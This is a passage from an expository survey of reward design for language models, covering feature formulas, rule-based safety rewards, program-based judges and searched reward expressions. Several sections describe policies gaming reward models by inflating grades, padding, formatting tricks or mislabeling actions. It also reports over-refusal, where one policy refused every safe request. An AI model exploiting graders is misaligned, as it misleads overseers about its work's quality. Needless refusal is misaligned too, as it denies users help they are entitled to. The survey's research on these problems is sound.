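| Formula with Flan-T5 grades | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Neural | 0.665 | 0.057 |

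On the forum data, selecting harder with the neural proxy had almost no consistent effect on the gold score, but selecting harder with either formula nearly always raised it.

This is good evidence that a formula over graded features can withstand moderate selection better than a neural model trained on the same small dataset. The GPT-3.5 formula had an easier test, because cost limited it to n = 16. In Gao and colleagues' units, that is about 1.4 from the starting policy, compared with 2.1 for n = 256 and 3.2 for their maximum n of 60,000. A rank correlation also measures only whether the two scores move together, so it can stay high while the gap between them grows. Best-of-n sampling can only choose among replies that a small model would write anyway. Go and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, which could have discovered text that the grader scores too highly.

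A weighted sum makes it easier to see how optimization changes the replies. As n grew, the grades for detail and attention to context rose faster than the grade for readability. A developer who saw this could lower a weight before the replies became bloated, whereas with a single neural score, they would see only that it had risen.

### Formulas added to a neural reward model

OpenAI used a formula for a narrower purpose, to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse unsafe requests. In the design by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, the formula supplements a neural reward model that judges only helpfulness:

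total reward = neural reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the features φ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the reply is true, for example that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's values. Five more features combine these statements into classes, from an ideal reply to one with disallowed content. The number of features ranges from 18 to 23, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse firmly or refuse with extra care, as when a user mentions self-harm.

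To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of differing quality to each prompt and used their written rules to rank them. They then minimized the hinge loss

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts of each type are enough. Humans labeled only 518 replies, and the researchers used those labels to refine the grader's instructions.

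The neural model alone gave similar scores to perfect refusals, rude refusals and replies with disallowed content. Adding the formula separated their scores and put them in the right order. Mu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had team members judge the replies without knowing which policy had written them. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

| Reward | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
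|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Neural, with human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Neural helpfulness model plus formula | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The formula gave the best balance, though the model trained on human safety data produced less unsafe content. Human labels had caused trouble earlier in the project. Some labelers favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The first policy trained on the labels also refused every safe request in the test set, because the data had too few comparisons in which a helpful answer beat an unnecessary refusal. The researchers had to repair the dataset and train again. The formula penalizes unnecessary refusals directly, so it doesn't depend on having enough examples of them.

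The formula was almost sufficient by itself on safety-related prompts. When Mu and colleagues removed the neural score for those prompts, the policy refused safe requests only slightly more often. When both are used, a large enough gain in the neural score can outweigh a broken rule, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone everything that the combined score rewards. Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, where few people could write the rules.

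Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, avoid writing rules by extracting them from preferences. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, 256 pairs of replies and had it explain why the preferred reply in each was better. The model then turned its reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which typically reduced the list to 1% or 2% of its original size. One rule is to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. During training, a smaller language model decides whether a reply satisfies each rule, and the reward, before the usual KL penalty, is

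total reward = neural reward + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5

All the rules count equally. A reply that satisfies three quarters of them gains nothing from the rules, and one that satisfies them all gains 2.5.

An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length. Without the rules it won 15.1%, and the best of the other baselines, trained with settings that limited length, won 16.8%. Much of the gain seems to come from brevity. For every rule, the grader also required the reply to be concise, and without that requirement the win rate fell to 16.5%.

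Wang and Xiong also trained for a second pass over the data to look for over-optimization. On prompts like those in training, the policy trained on the neural reward alone got worse, while the policies trained with rules or with limits on length held steady. On a different set of prompts, the policy trained with rules finished with a win rate about five points above the baselines. Each check used 128 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The lead is convincing mainly because it lasted over many checks.

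Measured features can also be inputs to a neural reward model. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt as extra inputs. The reward adds a weighted sum of the network's representation of the text, a weighted sum of the four features, and terms that multiply the representation and the features together. Accuracy on pairs rose by 7 to 11 percentage points for every model. The best model improved from 72% to 83% with all four features. Toxicity alone raised its accuracy to 78%, similarity to 77%, length to 75% and refusal to 74%.

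These gains are surprising because the features barely differ between preferred and rejected replies. The average lengths were 956 and 940 characters, about 72–73% of each group counted as refusals, and the similarity scores were almost identical. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the features help through their interactions with each other and with the text. If so, a formula using only these four features would probably predict preferences poorly, though they didn't test one.

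The interactions also make the model hard to interpret. If the text representation contains 1,024 numbers, multiplying each by four features adds 4,096 weights. So the researchers estimated afterward how much each word had contributed to a score. In one case, "alcohol" contributed most to the score of a reply that suggested deep breaths instead of drinking. They attribute this to the word's context. That explanation is plausible, but readers still can't use it to predict how the word will affect the next reply. The researchers didn't train a policy on the model, so it's unknown how well the model resists exploitation.

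### Whether values have a short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that human values have no short description because evolution gave people many separate drives, and what they care about depends on all of them. In his essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he imagines an agent that has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and that might fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent experience. On this view, omitting a single value from a formula is a serious error, because a strong optimizer will sacrifice that value for any gain in the others.

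The designs above give this objection some support. Four features were enough to reward relevance and detail but not truth, and refusals alone required about 20. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a chatbot's behavior in general. They had a language model convert Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document about how the chatbot should behave, into 329 separate items to grade, including overstated certainty and excessively harsh feedback. The researchers used 89 of these in their experiments, mainly because the others rarely came up, and calculated the reward as a weighted sum of the grades.

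The usual reply is that the features can be complex while the formula stays simple. Yudkowsky's claim concerns the whole description, including whatever measures the features. The formula by Go and colleagues has 14 weights, but its grades came from a network that had learned from a great deal of text what people mean by "helpful." In the case of Flan-T5, that network had at least 3 billion parameters, so the full description is still long. The formula separates recognizing a quality from weighting it, and only the weighting has to be short enough to read.

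This separation helped Gaebler and colleagues correct an unwanted weight. They fitted the weights to the preferences of language models guided by the constitution. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the formula gave a positive weight to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the constitution discourages it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They then used the corrected formula to select replies and trained the model on them. Afterward, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text not in the training data.

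Another experiment added gender bias to the preference labels for job recommendations. As the bias increased, policies trained with neural reward models recommended more stereotypical jobs and films, while policies trained with the formula changed little. One feature measured whether the model treated men and women differently, but none recorded the direction of the difference, so the formula had no direct way to reward stereotypes. The limited list of features was therefore an advantage here.

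A neural reward model could represent far more complicated values, but it can learn only what its training data reveal, and it may learn biases too. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to both approaches. It is least serious in narrow domains such as refusals, where people can write down most of what they want.

### Features that nobody can read

Moving the complexity into the features makes it harder to inspect, because a person can trace a score back only to the grades. In the extreme case, the formula "reward = helpfulness grade" is easy to read, but the neural network that assigns the grade is the actual reward model.

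The grades can also be wrong. Mu and colleagues found that their smallest grader correctly judged statements about replies 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest. Policies trained with small graders refused too many safe requests, even though the rules were the same. When Wang and Xiong repeated each of their grader's yes-or-no decisions 100 times with random sampling, the more common answer came up about 83% of the time on average. They turned off this randomness during training, which made the grades repeatable but no more accurate.

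Using many features gives less protection against exploitation when one language model grades them all, as is usually the case. Suppose a policy learns to add a phrase that raises GPT-3.5's grade for helpfulness by one standard deviation without improving the reply. The formula by Go and colleagues then predicts that 56% of people would prefer the reply with the phrase over the same reply without it. If the phrase raises all 13 grades by one standard deviation each, the score rises by 1.18 and the prediction becomes 77%. An error that affects many grades at once is plausible, since most of the grades in their data rose and fell together.

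Changing the formula's weights can't fix a faulty grade. Gaebler and colleagues note that even with a heavy penalty on sycophancy, the formula can favor the more sycophantic of two replies if the grader gives that reply the lower sycophancy score. Averaging several grades would remove random errors, but not a consistent mistake that a policy had learned to trigger. In their experiments, the formula only chose among existing replies. They leave open how well it would work if a policy wrote new replies to get a higher score.

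Looking inside the network is not yet a reliable solution. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying neural reward models, can divide a score among the network's components and then measure each component's effect by intervening on it. In two production reward models, a component's share of the score didn't predict its measured effect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the reward as a simple combination of features that a second network extracts from the first. People don't have to choose the features in advance, but they still have to work out what each one means.

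Counted features don't have this problem, and judges written as code can check many other properties of a reply. But policies can also exploit simple counts, as the 351-token replies in Kim and Seo's experiments showed.

### Three replies preferred in a cycle

Formulas and neural reward models share a limit that even perfect features wouldn't remove. Both give each reply a single score, which always puts replies in a consistent order, but a group's combined preferences may have no such order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of raters prefer reply A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, each of the three comparisons comes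 out two to one.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. A must therefore score 0.69 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C, which puts A 1.39 above C. But the third comparison requires C to score 0.69 more than A, so no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, so a policy learns nothing from it about which reply to write. A model that ranks the replies in a strict order can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs, and so agrees with at most five ninths of the individual judgments. Matching the majority on every pair would mean agreeing with two thirds.

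Better features don't necessarily improve a formula's predictions. In the example, A has only the first of two features, B has only the second, and C has both. A formula that uses only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. One of them beats B two thirds of the time and the other one third, so their results against B average out to even, which hides the cycle. Adding the second feature lets the formula distinguish all three replies, but no scores fit the cycle, so the best prediction is still an even split.

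Dong and colleagues prove a more general version of this tradeoff. Richer features reduce the error from treating different replies as the same, but they can increase the error from cycles. In tests on data that included people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. The result applies to features a neural network learns as well as to those a person chooses.

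In the three-rater example, a separate score for each rater would remove the conflict, because each rater's own ranking is consistent. A developer using a formula could keep the same features and fit different weights for each person or group. The developer would then have to decide whose weights to use in training the policy, and the comparisons don't determine that choice.

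## Python programs as judges of chat replies

People chose the structure of every formula in the designs above, but a language model can do this too, and can write whole programs instead of weighted sums. Developers already use language models to judge which of two replies is better, but this is slow and expensive for millions of pairs, and nobody can check how the model reached a verdict. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) presents PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge Automated Model Assessment), a system that instead asks a language model to write its judging rules once, as Python programs. The programs then judge replies without the model.

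### From ten rubrics to one verdict

*Codifying the Judge* starts with ten rubrics, short descriptions of qualities such as relevance, readability, completeness and logical coherence. The researchers kept only qualities that code could measure. The project page specifies eight program variants for each rubric, for a total of 80 candidates. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs for the main experiments from one rubric at a time and ten labeled examples. Each program takes a question and one reply and returns a number. The programs may use only light, standard Python libraries, so none calls a neural network. A text comparison filters out any program that closely resembles an earlier one.

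The programs score on different scales, so PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1. Each program then votes for the reply it scored higher, but abstains if the difference is no larger than its threshold, which is between 0 and 0.14. With a threshold of 0.05, a program that scores two replies 0.62 and 0.55 votes for the first, but one that scores them 0.62 and 0.60 abstains. The researchers set each threshold to maximize the program's accuracy on up to 500 labeled pairs kept separate from the test data. They used the same pairs to drop programs that were right less than half the time and to select the most accurate of the rest, which left between 8 and 21 programs, depending on the dataset.

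The remaining programs vote, and the more reliable ones count for more. PAJAMA estimates their reliability with Snorkel, a tool for combining noisy labels, which infers each program's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. In the simplest version of this calculation, programs make mistakes independently, and a program with accuracy p has a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

A program that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If one program of the first kind votes for reply A and two of the second kind vote for reply B, A leads by about 0.29, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57 that A is better. A simple majority vote would choose B. The weights assume that programs make mistakes independently. When two programs make the same mistake for the same reason, it counts twice, which is one reason to remove near-duplicates.

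A probability of 0.57 is not much better than a coin toss. PAJAMA can pass such uncertain pairs to a language model, along with pairs on which every program abstains.

### What a single program measures

One program in the 2026 paper scores logical coherence. It compares the words used in different parts of a reply to see how far the topic drifts, and combines several such measurements into a score using weights set by the language model. It also subtracts points for contradictions and for text that breaks off.

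Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the first version of PAJAMA with 52 programs written by GPT-4o. One of the simpler programs divides the number of different words in a reply by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six and scores 0.83. The ratio penalizes repetition, but it also tends to fall as a text gets longer, and any one-word reply gets a perfect score of 1. Another program measures relevance by the overlap between the words of the reply and those of the question, so a reply that just repeated the question would get the highest score. Anyone who reads the code can find these weaknesses in a few minutes. They matter less in a committee, where other programs can outvote a faulty one.

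The committee's programs are short and have no source of facts, so none of them can check whether a claim is true. The rubric for factual accuracy uses signs of reliability instead, such as citations, names, dates and suitable hedging. A false reply can have all of these, with invented dates. Kim and Seo's formula for open-ended questions had much the same weakness, because it had no term for truth.

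### Accuracy and speed

Huang and colleagues tested the committees on five datasets of paired replies, without help from a language model. When a committee abstained, they chose a reply at random. The table compares the programs with OLMo-2-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, and with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Dataset | Source of the test labels | Programs | OLMo-2-13B | GPT-5 Thinking |
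|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 85.7% | 95.1% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 75.2% | 82.6% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 58.8% | 68.4% |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 67.8% | 66.3% | 72.1% |
| All test pairs | | 78.1% | 79.7% | 85.7% |

The programs' two best results are on the datasets labeled by GPT-4, where accuracy means agreement with GPT-4. On the two datasets with human labels, they matched the labels 70% to 72% of the time. On MultiPref, they beat GPT-5 Thinking, but GPT-4.1 beat both with 75.6%.

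The test pairs were also easier than those a reward model would score in practice. In a June 2026 draft with the same accuracy figures, Huang and colleagues explain that they removed ties and pairs that differed only slightly in quality. They also left out coding and mathematics, where running the code or checking the answer is a better test than any measure of style.

The programs judged 439 pairs per second on an ordinary processor, about 47 times as many as OLMo-2-13B judged on a graphics card. But OLMo-2-13B is not especially accurate for its size. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest judge that matched the programs' accuracy, has less than a quarter as many parameters and scored 78.7% at 36 pairs per second, so the programs were only about 12 times as fast. Gemma 3 4B scored 84.1% at 30 pairs per second.

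Combining the programs with a weak language model worked better than using either alone. OLMo-2-7B scored 75.0% by itself. When it judged only the third of pairs where the programs' verdicts were least certain, accuracy rose to 80.0% and judging was almost three times as fast. The programs and the model must therefore make partly different mistakes. With a strong language model, the programs save time but reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B scored about 88% alone and 84% when it judged only the least certain third. A neural network still decides the difficult pairs, and a person can't trace those verdicts through the code.

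### How much the judges overfit

Even the largest committee has only 21 thresholds and 21 weights to fit, although the choice of programs from the pool of 80 also depends on the labeled pairs. Huang and colleagues tested the programs written for each dataset on the other four. Accuracy was on average only 1.6 points lower than with programs written for the dataset being tested, and the drop was less than 2 points in 15 of the 20 combinations. The programs written for Preference-700K did worst, losing 6.9 points on JudgeLM and 5.2 on Prometheus.

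These results show that the code can be used with more than one dataset. But the researchers chose the programs and set the thresholds again using labels from each new dataset, so the results don't show how a finished committee would perform on unfamiliar replies without new labels.

When the researchers fitted the voting weights on only 5% of the examples, or 25 pairs for most datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. They kept the same committee throughout, so 25 labeled pairs may not be enough to build one. Selection matters because individual programs are weak. Programs in the pool were right 62% of the time on average. Twenty random programs voting together reached 71%, and adding 30 more brought almost no improvement.

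The rubrics and the language model that writes the programs seem to matter more than the amount of data used to fit the weights. Without rubrics, the programs repeated one another and only six to eight were kept. Accuracy on JudgeLM fell from 81.1% to 66.6%, although it rose by about a point on PandaLM. When GPT-4o wrote the programs instead of Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on Prometheus and 8.3 on JudgeLM.

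### Reward models trained on the programs' verdicts

The programs can also label data for a neural reward model. Huang and colleagues used them to relabel 20,000 pairs from Prometheus and 20,000 from JudgeLM, all of which GPT-4 had already labeled. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on each set of labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Writing the programs cost about $7 per dataset, whereas labeling the pairs with GPT-4 would cost an estimated $364 for Prometheus and $296 for JudgeLM.

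They tested the reward models on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which has four categories designed to cover ordinary chat, trickier chat comparisons, reasoning and safety.

| Training data and labels | Same dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 97.2% | 68.4% | 38.8% | 55.7% | 46.0% | 52.2% |
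| Prometheus, programs | 92.2% | 79.3% | 30.0% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 38.8% | 65.1% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | 82.8% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 61.0% | 61.6% |

The programs' labels did worse than GPT-4's on the home datasets and better on RewardBench. GPT-4 had an advantage on the home datasets because it also supplied their test labels. The RewardBench result suggests better generalization, but all four reward models score poorly there, given that guessing scores 50%. For comparison, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 93.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 85.2% for one with 0.6 billion, both trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs.

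The GPT-4 baseline in the 2026 experiment is also weaker than in the first version of the work. In 2025, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a smaller and older model, on about 60,000 Prometheus pairs. It scored 91.9% on Chat and 82.3% on Reasoning when trained on GPT-4's labels, and 75.0% and 59.5% when trained on the programs' labels. The programs' labels gave better results only on Chat Hard, by 2.2 points. In the 2026 experiment, the larger model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 68.4% on Chat and 55.7% on Reasoning. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the amount of data, but the contrast makes it doubtful that program labels are better in general.

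The higher Reasoning score with the programs' JudgeLM labels probably doesn't reflect better reasoning either. That reward model ranked 97.5% of the mathematics pairs correctly but only about 48% of the coding pairs, which is no better than chance. Each mathematics pair contains a correct answer written by a person and a faulty one written by a language model, while each coding pair contains correct code and code with bugs. The reward model therefore probably learned to recognize the difference in style between people's answers and a language model's.

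Chat Hard contains pairs meant to catch judges that rely on appearance. Many come from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In one group, a weaker language model answered the question and a stronger one answered a similar but different question, so the wrong reply tends to look better. When the training data came from Prometheus, the model trained on the programs' labels chose correctly in only 15% of these pairs, compared with 40% for the model trained on GPT-4's labels. When the data came from JudgeLM, the model trained on the programs' labels did better, with 45% compared with 35%. All four results are below the 50% expected by chance, so neither source of labels taught the model to choose the correct reply over a more polished one.

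However good the labels are, the reward model trained on them is still a neural network. A person can't read the rules it learned, even though they can read the programs that produced the labels.

### Repairing a judge by editing its code

Huang and colleagues tested the eight programs selected for Prometheus for five kinds of bias, starting with pairs of equally good replies. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of the two replies. For each of the other four biases, they changed one reply without improving it. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed as a result, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the altered reply won.

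They then told Claude Code, a coding agent, to find and remove any rules in the programs that rewarded superficial features. Among other edits, the agent removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headers that end in a colon.

| Change | Flip rate before repair | Flip rate after repair | Win rate before repair | Win rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the opposite order | 0% | 0% | – | – |
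| Rich formatting and emojis | 23.1% | 13.7% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| Fake or irrelevant citations | 20.3% | 17.3% | 47.1% | 43.2% |
| Male-only perspective | 7.7% | 3.7% | 46.3% | 36.2% |
| Added filler | 9.3% | 3.3% | 16.8% | 9.7% |
| Average | 12.1% | 7.6% | 39.8% | 35.6% |

Even before the repair, the programs had a lower average flip rate than any of the nine language models tested, but only because of the first row, which shows the effect of changing the order of the replies. The programs score each reply separately, so order can't affect their verdicts, whereas the language models changed between 40% and 94% of theirs. On the other four tests, the programs' flip rate averaged 15.1% before the repair and 9.5% after it, compared with 6.1% for Gemma 3 12B.

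The two worst results were predictable from the rubrics. One rubric explicitly rewards lists, bullet points and headers, the rubric for factual accuracy treats citations as a good sign, and the programs followed both. With a neural judge, the researchers could have measured the same biases but couldn't have found the lines that caused them.

Editing is also fast. At the speed measured on Prometheus, the committee could rescore 20,000 pairs in under a minute after a change.

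Understanding one edited line isn't enough to predict how the committee's vote will change, so anyone who repairs a readable judge still has to test the whole committee again. After the repair, formatting changed fewer verdicts, but richly formatted replies won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%. Removing a bonus for lists shouldn't by itself help a reply that contains lists. But the agent made many edits at once, and some of them may have changed which reply the programs preferred before formatting was added, or removed a penalty that had offset the bonus. The published figures don't separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues count a higher win rate as worse, but the replies were equally good, so a judge that ignored formatting might well choose the formatted one about half the time, and neither figure is clearly better by that standard.

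The repair instructions named four biases and described how the researchers had altered the replies. The tests therefore show that an agent can reduce biases it is told about, but not whether it can discover others. The results for the edited programs cover only these bias tests, so it is unclear whether the programs still predict people's preferences as well as before.

### Whether a committee can be audited

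A person can trace any verdict of the committee by running each program, writing down its vote and adding up the weights. This takes more work than tracing a path through a decision tree, but is feasible with eight programs. Predicting verdicts is much harder because adding a sentence to a reply changes its length, vocabulary and overlap with the question. Each of these changes may affect several programs, and a program's vote changes only when a difference in scores crosses a threshold.

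Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied a mathematical version of this problem by asking how long a computer needs to explain the verdict of several models that vote. One kind of explanation is a set of features that guarantees the verdict, whatever values the other features take. For a single decision tree or linear model, a computer can quickly check whether a given set does this. For a vote among many such models, even tiny ones, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Two linear models are enough to make the problem hard, but it stays manageable for a small number of decision trees.

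PAJAMA's programs can mix weighted sums with if-then rules, so they don't fit either category exactly. The weighted sums suggest they are closer to the harder case. But these are worst-case results, and a particular committee of eight programs may be easy to explain. Still, making each program shorter doesn't guarantee that people can understand the vote. Using fewer programs may help more, but it also lowers accuracy.

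### From judging pairs to training a policy

The committee compares two replies, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. A developer could use a weighted sum of the programs' rescaled scores, but the accuracy tests used a different judge, which counted a small difference between a program's two scores as an abstention and a large one as a single vote. The programs' votes can also form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, with reply A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as can happen with people's preferences.

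Huang and colleagues didn't train a policy against the programs or against the reward models that learned from them, so we don't know how well either resists exploitation. The bias tests are a much weaker challenge because they apply one fixed change to each reply, while a policy can try many changes and repeat those that raise its score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) warns that a policy trained on fixed criteria can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, regardless of content. A policy could exploit PAJAMA's formatting rubric in the same way.

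*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. A developer could similarly use a different group of PAJAMA's programs each time, so that a policy would gain less from exploiting a fault in any one of them. This wouldn't help with false statements, because none of the programs can recognize them.

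## Reward expressions found by search and used to train agents

Huang and colleagues chose PAJAMA's programs by their agreement with labels. When developers can measure success directly, they can instead train a policy on each candidate reward, measure how often the policy succeeds, and keep the reward that produced the best policy. LISR, the method that evolved the PixelCopter reward, worked partly this way. If a policy exploits a flaw in a candidate reward, the policy succeeds less often and the search discards that reward.

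A developer who can already measure success may still need another reward, because success is often too rare to learn from. In Niekum's (2010) *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a simulated animal lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its fitness is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward equal to fitness gives no credit for drinking, so the animal must discover by chance that drinking makes eating possible. Also rewarding the animal for not being thirsty can help it learn this sooner.

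Niekum searched for such rewards with genetic programming, using the animal's hunger and thirst as inputs. Animals trained on the best evolved reward gained more fitness than those trained on fitness itself or on the best reward from an earlier brute-force search. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs barely slowed the search. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, the longer study by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), found that the improvement was slight when the environment stayed the same and larger when it changed or the animals had short lives.

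### Training a model to propose rewards

Genetic programming keeps good formulas, but its way of changing them doesn't improve with experience. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train the model that proposes the formulas. Their method, DERL, uses a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that can write only numbers, parentheses, arithmetic signs and the names of a few checks.

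At each step, the proposer writes eight expressions. Each expression trains its own policy on 80% of the training tasks. An expression's score is the share of the other 20% that its policy completes, or 0 if the expression doesn't run. The proposer's weights then shift toward expressions that scored above the average of the eight.

The proposer and the policies both learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to a reward expression or multiplying the whole expression by a positive number therefore doesn't affect training, and only the relative sizes of its terms matter.

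One test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The policy labels each action with a purpose, such as exploring or planning, and a simple rule checks whether the action fits its label. The proposer has four checks to combine:

g₁ = 1 if the policy completes the task, otherwise 0

g₂, g₃, g₄ = share of steps that pass the rule in the first, middle and last third of the attempt

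One expression that the search found is

reward = g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3

Suppose the policy completes a task in six steps, and the rule scores them 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The four checks are then 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 − 0 = 1.25. If the last two steps had also passed, g₄ would be 1 and the reward would fall to 0.92. A reader can see that the expression penalizes good late steps, but it isn't clear why it should.

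There may be no reason, because scores vary too much between trials to show whether g₄ should have a plus or a minus sign. Cheng and colleagues list the proposals from the first four steps of one run, and this expression appears twice, with scores of 85.9% and 89.8%. Another expression, equivalent to g₁ + g₂/2 + g₃/4 + g₄/8, rewards good late steps and scored between 87.5% and 89.3% in four trials.

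The best expression in the first batch, with a score of 89.5%, is even stranger:

reward = g₁(g₂ + 2g₃/3) + g₄ − 4(g₂ − 1) − 2

A policy that completes the task and passes every check gets a reward of 0.67, while one that fails the task and every check gets 2. Most people who worked this out would reject the expression. But the highest possible reward, 3.67, goes to a policy that completes the task and passes the later checks but fails all the early ones, so the trained policy may have learned to complete the task while mislabeling its early actions. A reader could predict this from the expression but couldn't see it in the success rate.

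### Results on agent tasks and mathematics

Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The basic version finds one expression and uses it to train a new policy from start to finish. The full version searches again after each stage of training, so the final policy learns from a sequence of expressions (ten on ALFWorld). Both train policies with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on familiar task types and on types excluded from both the search and the training. ScienceWorld is a similar text-based simulation with school science tasks.

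| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, held out | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (g₁) | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Plain average of the checks | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| Best hand-designed reward | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| One found expression | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| Sequence of found expressions | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

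On ALFWorld, the average of the checks helped a lot on familiar tasks but hardly at all on held-out ones, while the expressions found by search helped on both. Because the validation tasks used to choose the expressions were all of familiar types, this is good evidence that a formula chosen for the success of the policy it trains can carry over to new tasks.

The gains on ScienceWorld's held-out tasks were smaller. The single expression's 95% confidence interval runs from 27.6% to 32.6%, just above the hand-designed reward's 26.5%, which was published without any measure of variation. The sequence of expressions raised success from 47.7% to 98.2% on the kinds of task used in training, but added only about one point on held-out ones.

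In mathematics, the outcome reward is already reliable, so searching for a better one helps less. The four checks were whether the final answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains markers such as "Step 1," and whether the correct answer appears anywhere. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on both GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

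| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 82.6% | 58.8% |
| Outcome plus format | 86.4% | 55.9% |
| Plain average of the checks | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| One found expression | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Sequence of found expressions | 87.6% | 60.2% |

Averaging the checks lowered accuracy on MATH by 3 points, and by 4.2 points when the policy trained on MATH alone. Under the average, a boxed wrong answer with step markers earns 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer in the same format. One expression found by search, g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.1(g₃ + g₄), gives the wrong answer 0.6 and the correct one 1.7, so format accounts for about a third of the full reward. The expressions found by search beat the outcome reward on MATH by only 1.4 to 1.8 points.

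### What the search contributes

The search trains many policies, so its advantage could come just from trying many rewards. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave three proposers the same checks and budget of 56 policies on GSM8K. Two were the trained proposer and the untrained one, which amounts to random search. The third was GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, which was given the previous scores but not trained. The table gives the average test accuracy of the policies from the first and last steps, and the accuracy of a final policy trained on each proposer's best expression.

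| Proposer | First step | Last step | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 75.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| Random search | 76.1% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

The outcome reward alone gave 75.8%. Only the trained proposer improved over time, so training it helped, though it finished just 2 points ahead of GPT-4o. A newer language model might also make better use of the scores in its prompt.

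Changing the checks reduced final accuracy only slightly. Removing the box, step-marker or loose-match check lowered it from 79.2% to between 77.9% and 78.9%. When the sign of the box check was reversed, so that it penalized correct formatting, the proposer learned to correct for this by giving the check a negative weight, and accuracy was 77.8%. All these results were better than the outcome reward's.

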